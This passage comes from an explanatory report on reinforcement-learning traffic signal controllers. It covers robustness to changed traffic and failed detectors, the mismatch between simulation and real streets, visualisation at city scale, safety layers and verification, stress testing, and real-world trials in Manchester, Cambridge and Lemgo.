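| MPLight | 0.1% longer (± 6) | 45% | 2% longer (± 33) | 28% |
| CoLight | 0.2% longer (± 6) | 50% | Could not run | – |
| TinyLight | 63% longer (± 173) | 50% | Could not run | – |

The figures after ± show how widely the results varied between cases.

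The Manhattan test was mild because the new traffic was the same vehicles leaving up to a minute earlier or later. The performance of four controllers hardly changed. TinyLight did no worse in half of the cases, but its travel times rose by 63% on average, so they must have risen far more than that in some of the other cases. Someone who inspected one of the good cases would have had no warning of these increases.

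The Los Angeles averages can mislead too. MPLight's travel times rose by only 2% on average, but they rose in 72% of cases. Large improvements in the remaining cases must have offset most of the losses.

CoLight and TinyLight could not run in Los Angeles because their networks require a fixed set of phases and the intersections there have several layouts, unlike those in Manhattan, which all have the same one. The MARLens actors, with their two phase outputs, have the same limitation. *AnyLight* (Bustaffa, 2026) avoids it by filling unused inputs with placeholder values and blocking phases that an intersection does not have. One network can then control many kinds of intersection, though not necessarily well.

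The short formulas that Xie and colleagues derived from the neural networks worked better on new roads than the neural networks did. In transfers among all seven road networks, travel times were on average 54% shorter with formulas that imitated FRAP than with the transferred FRAP networks. Xie and colleagues caution that the FRAP networks may have deteriorated when transferred, so the comparison does not establish that the formulas controlled the new roads well.

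A learned controller can still perform well when traffic changes moderately. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated an intersection in Kuwait using measured hourly traffic volumes. The learned controller cut average delay by 34% compared with actuated control. It kept an advantage when demand rose or fell by 15%, and when it was trained on weekday traffic and tested on weekend traffic. These results are good evidence for that range of demand at one intersection, but they don't show how the controller would perform during a road closure or with a failed detector.

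### Failed detectors and imperfect simulators

*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) reports how detector failures affected a learned controller in simulation. With working detectors, travel time under the controller was 33% shorter than under actuated signals and 41% shorter than under a fixed plan. Four detector-failure scenarios lengthened it by 28% to 116%. In two of them, the controller did worse than the fixed plan, which needs no detectors.

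Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it cannot rely on any one of them. Training with dropout limited the increase to between 10% and 42%, and the controller then did better than the fixed plan in all four versions. Inspecting episodes with perfect queue counts would not have revealed how much the two training methods differed.

The simulated street can also differ from the real one. Müller (2024), in *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen*, describes a project that used a learned controller to run a real signal in the German town of Lemgo. He lists five sources of mismatch: driving behaviour, vehicle characteristics, traffic volumes and patterns, the shape of the intersection, and sensor noise.

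A small mismatch between the simulator and real traffic can have a large effect. Suppose vehicles on a single-lane road cross the stop line every 2 seconds in the simulator, but real drivers take 2.5 seconds, a difference that none of the MARLens views would show. The simulated road can carry the 1,800 vehicles per hour of the first MARLens traffic stage, but the real one can carry only 1,440, so its queue would grow by six vehicles a minute even if the light never turned red.

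Müller and a colleague studied two ways to reduce the gap. Domain randomisation varies the simulator during training, for example by making drivers slower or sensors noisier, so that the agent learns a policy that works in many versions of it. Meta-learning trains an agent to adapt quickly to new conditions. Both depend on designers choosing variations that resemble the real street.

Some problems do not appear in any traffic simulator. In Lemgo, a wireless link between the cameras and the control cabinet had outages, and the team found that a lower radio frequency was more stable.

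### From four agents to 48

A city network would also be harder to display. The table compares the MARLens test network with one the size of Manhattan's, assuming each agent still contributes six inputs to every critic.

| | 4 agents | 48 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible directed links between agents | 12 | 2,256 |
| Phase bands | 4 | 48 |
| Actor and critic trees | 8 | 96 |
| Inputs to each critic | 24 | 288 |
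| Decisions in one episode | 640 | 7,680 |

The number of links grows fastest, because each of n agents can affect n − 1 others, giving n × (n − 1) links. The number of timelines grows only in proportion to the number of agents, so a user could still scroll through 48 bands. However, MARLens uses colour to identify agents in the chords, bars and trees, and nobody can reliably tell 48 colours apart. Zhang and colleagues accept that real applications need more intersections and may need better designs.

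MARLens already has one filter, which hides every chord not connected to the agent a user points at. With 48 agents, this leaves at most 94 chords, 47 in each direction. That may be manageable, but the user must already know which agent to examine.

Another option is to draw links only between neighbouring intersections. Manhattan's 16 by 3 grid has 77 pairs of neighbours, or 154 directed links. This keeps the links where traffic flows directly from one agent's intersection to another's, but leaves out effects that travel further, such as congestion that spreads back through several intersections.

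Grouping agents reduces the display more but can hide a fault. Eight groups of six agents have 56 directed links between groups. Suppose one agent in a group keeps west–east green all the time, while the other five divide green time equally between the two directions. The group's average is 58% west–east green time, which looks ordinary. Ranking individual agents by their longest red light would still expose the faulty one.

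A shared network such as AnyLight's would need one actor tree instead of 48, but that tree would have to cover every type of intersection, so it would probably be longer or match the network less closely.

### Limits outside the neural network

Engineers can guarantee some behaviour without understanding the agent's neural network. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, trained an agent for a simulated junction based on one in Greater Manchester. The agent could only request which movements should get green next. A separate signal controller carried out each request after the minimum green time had passed and left the required gap between conflicting greens, so the agent could not shorten either.

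This protects drivers from sudden changes but not from long waits. The agent could extend the same green by 0.6 seconds any number of times, so a bad policy could have kept the side roads on red indefinitely, as A1 and B1 did to north–south traffic in episode 17. A maximum green time enforced by the controller would prevent this.

A conflict monitor guards against faults in the controller itself. This separate device in the roadside cabinet checks which signal lamps have power. If it detects green lights for conflicting movements, it overrides the controller and makes the signals flash.

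Designers can also restrict the agent's options. Müller describes action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the agent picks one. For example, if an agent gives three phases probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the rules forbid the first, masking raises the other two to 0.75 and 0.25. The Lemgo team also used masking to block signal changes that shortened travel times but would have seemed odd to drivers, because drivers' expectations are hard to express in a reward. A safety layer enforced the official safety and traffic rules.

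Constrained learning, such as Satheesh and Powell's training penalties, gives weaker assurance than these fixed limits. But it suits goals that are hard to write as a fixed limit, such as sharing delay fairly between roads.

### Proving that a rule always holds

Formal verification aims to prove that a system obeys a rule for every possible input. For a MARLens actor with the queue limits assumed above, a computer could easily try all 194,481 observations, including those missing from the recordings. It could check, for instance, whether the actor always favours a direction with waiting vehicles when the other direction is empty.

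Larger intersections have too many combinations of queue lengths to check one by one. With 16 lanes, there are about 10²¹, so verification software has to calculate limits on the network's output for whole ranges of queue lengths at once.

A proof about single choices also does not establish how traffic will behave. To prove that no driver ever waits more than two minutes, engineers would need a model of how vehicles arrive and move, and the proof would hold only if that model were accurate. A timer is much easier to verify because it works the same way whatever the network requests. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, a follow-up to the Lemgo work, takes this approach for several linked junctions in a simulated street in Bremerhaven, using a safety controller alongside the learning algorithm to guarantee that the signals meet all safety requirements.

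### Stress tests and running without control

Stress tests look for failures that proofs do not cover, by simulating difficult conditions on purpose. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested agents at three levels of demand, with 100 simulated scenarios at each. The highest level was slightly above what the junction could serve. Average waiting times for agents trained with three of their reward functions were:

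| What the reward measured | Low demand (seconds) | Medium demand (seconds) | High demand (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |

Waiting times under the three agents differ by about a second at low demand, but at high demand vehicles wait twice as long under the worst agent as under the best. An engineer who watched only quiet traffic would have little reason to prefer one agent to another. These figures are optimistic, because Cabrejas Egea and colleagues trained ten agents with each reward and reported the best.

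If a controller completes 300 independent half-hour tests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If the controller ran all day, that rate would mean one half-hour with a serious failure about every two days. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real traffic.

Engineers can test the agent on live sensor data before it controls the lights, a setup often called shadow mode. The agent records the phases it would choose while the existing system operates the signals. This can reveal missing data, slow connections and observations that never occurred in training. But it cannot show how traffic would respond to the agent, because the queues in the data result from the existing system's decisions.

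A live computer model of the road can show some of what inspection cannot, by estimating how traffic would respond to a controller. CSCRS (2024), a US road safety research centre, describes a controller that researchers trained and tested on real-time traffic data from a corridor in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The accuracy of such estimates depends on how well the model reproduces the behaviour of real drivers.

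### Trials on real streets

Learned controllers have run real signals since at least 2020. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, to their knowledge, nobody had deployed one, and Müller calls the Lemgo signal the first in the world. Both overlook trials in Greater Manchester by VivaCity, a traffic-sensor company that employed several of Cabrejas Egea's team.

VivaCity expanded its trials in stages, as the company explains in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*. After training in simulation, the system controlled three neighbouring junctions independently, then five with a single agent. By 2021, VivaCity's automatic alerts for technical and performance problems had replaced continuous monitoring by people, and the system was controlling one junction from 7am to 7pm in a test against another control method.

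VivaCity reports that journeys at a Manchester junction averaged 43 seconds under its controller (57,660 journeys) and 55 seconds under the existing system (103,525 journeys). The samples are large, but the figures are the company's own, and the gain depends on how well the existing system was tuned. VivaCity wrote in Highways News that the performance of SCOOT, a common British adaptive system, often degrades by up to 30% over time. A learned controller could therefore beat a neglected system without being better than a well-maintained one.

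A trial in Cambridge used a stronger baseline. According to VivaCity, external evaluators compared its controller with a recently validated version of MOVA, another common British system. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a local public programme, reports that journey times for motor traffic were similar under both systems and that the new one brought significant benefits for walking and cycling. The evaluation plan in its *Smart Signals Pilot presentation* (2021) included bus journeys and waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists, so the evaluation could have detected harm that measuring only car traffic would miss.

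In Lemgo, the team compared the learned controller with the conventional one in nine pairs of periods with very similar traffic volumes. Each period lasted one to several hours. Travel times were about 10% shorter on average under the learned controller. Because queues could extend beyond the cameras' view, the team also checked Google data on vehicles up to 300 metres away in each direction. Travel times fell in those data too, which makes it less likely that the controller had just moved the queues out of view.

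Nine comparisons is still a small sample, and travel time does not measure safety. Serious conflicts are so rare that a trial of this length would probably not include one even if the controller made them more likely.

The Lemgo trial also revealed obstacles to wider use. Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023) concludes that the controller can respond optimally only to situations it has learned, and that each intersection will probably need its own training. It recommends retraining to keep performance high over the long term. Many of the authorities that approve signals were not yet prepared to assess a learned controller.

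Not every traffic signal described as AI uses reinforcement learning. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 Beijing intersections that can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and extend green lights by 1 to 15 seconds. Average speeds rose by about 21% in an area with 13 of these intersections. The article does not mention reinforcement learning, so this increase is not evidence about learned agents.

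### Choosing tests and investigating failures

Visual tools can help engineers decide what to test before a trial. A chart of the recorded queue combinations might show that the four approaches were never all busy at once, and an engineer could simulate that situation. If a decision tree's choice changes at five vehicles on B0A0, the engineer can test four, five and six vehicles there with different queues on the other roads.

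During a trial, a display could compare each new observation with the training records and warn staff when it finds no similar record, possibly before long delays develop.

Some deployed systems already include visual checks. *Smart Junctions 5G* describes an interface that VivaCity developed for Transport for Greater Manchester in a project with nine junctions and 57 sensors in Salford. The interface shows how busy each arm of a junction is, so staff can check whether the agent's decisions make sense. It also plots delays in the data network, which a replay of simulated traffic would not include. The interface is useful for monitoring, but as with MARLens, no published test measures how many faults people find with it.

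After a failure, investigators need to know whether the sensors, the agent or the signal controller caused it. A tool for real signals should therefore show the queues the sensors reported, the phase the agent requested and the phase drivers saw. MARLens draws only one phase band for each agent, which is enough in a simulation where the signals always follow the agent. If a 60-second maximum green had applied during episode 17, A1's band would have alternated between colours and might have looked healthy. A second band for the agent's requests could still have been solid green, showing that only the timer had let north–south traffic through.
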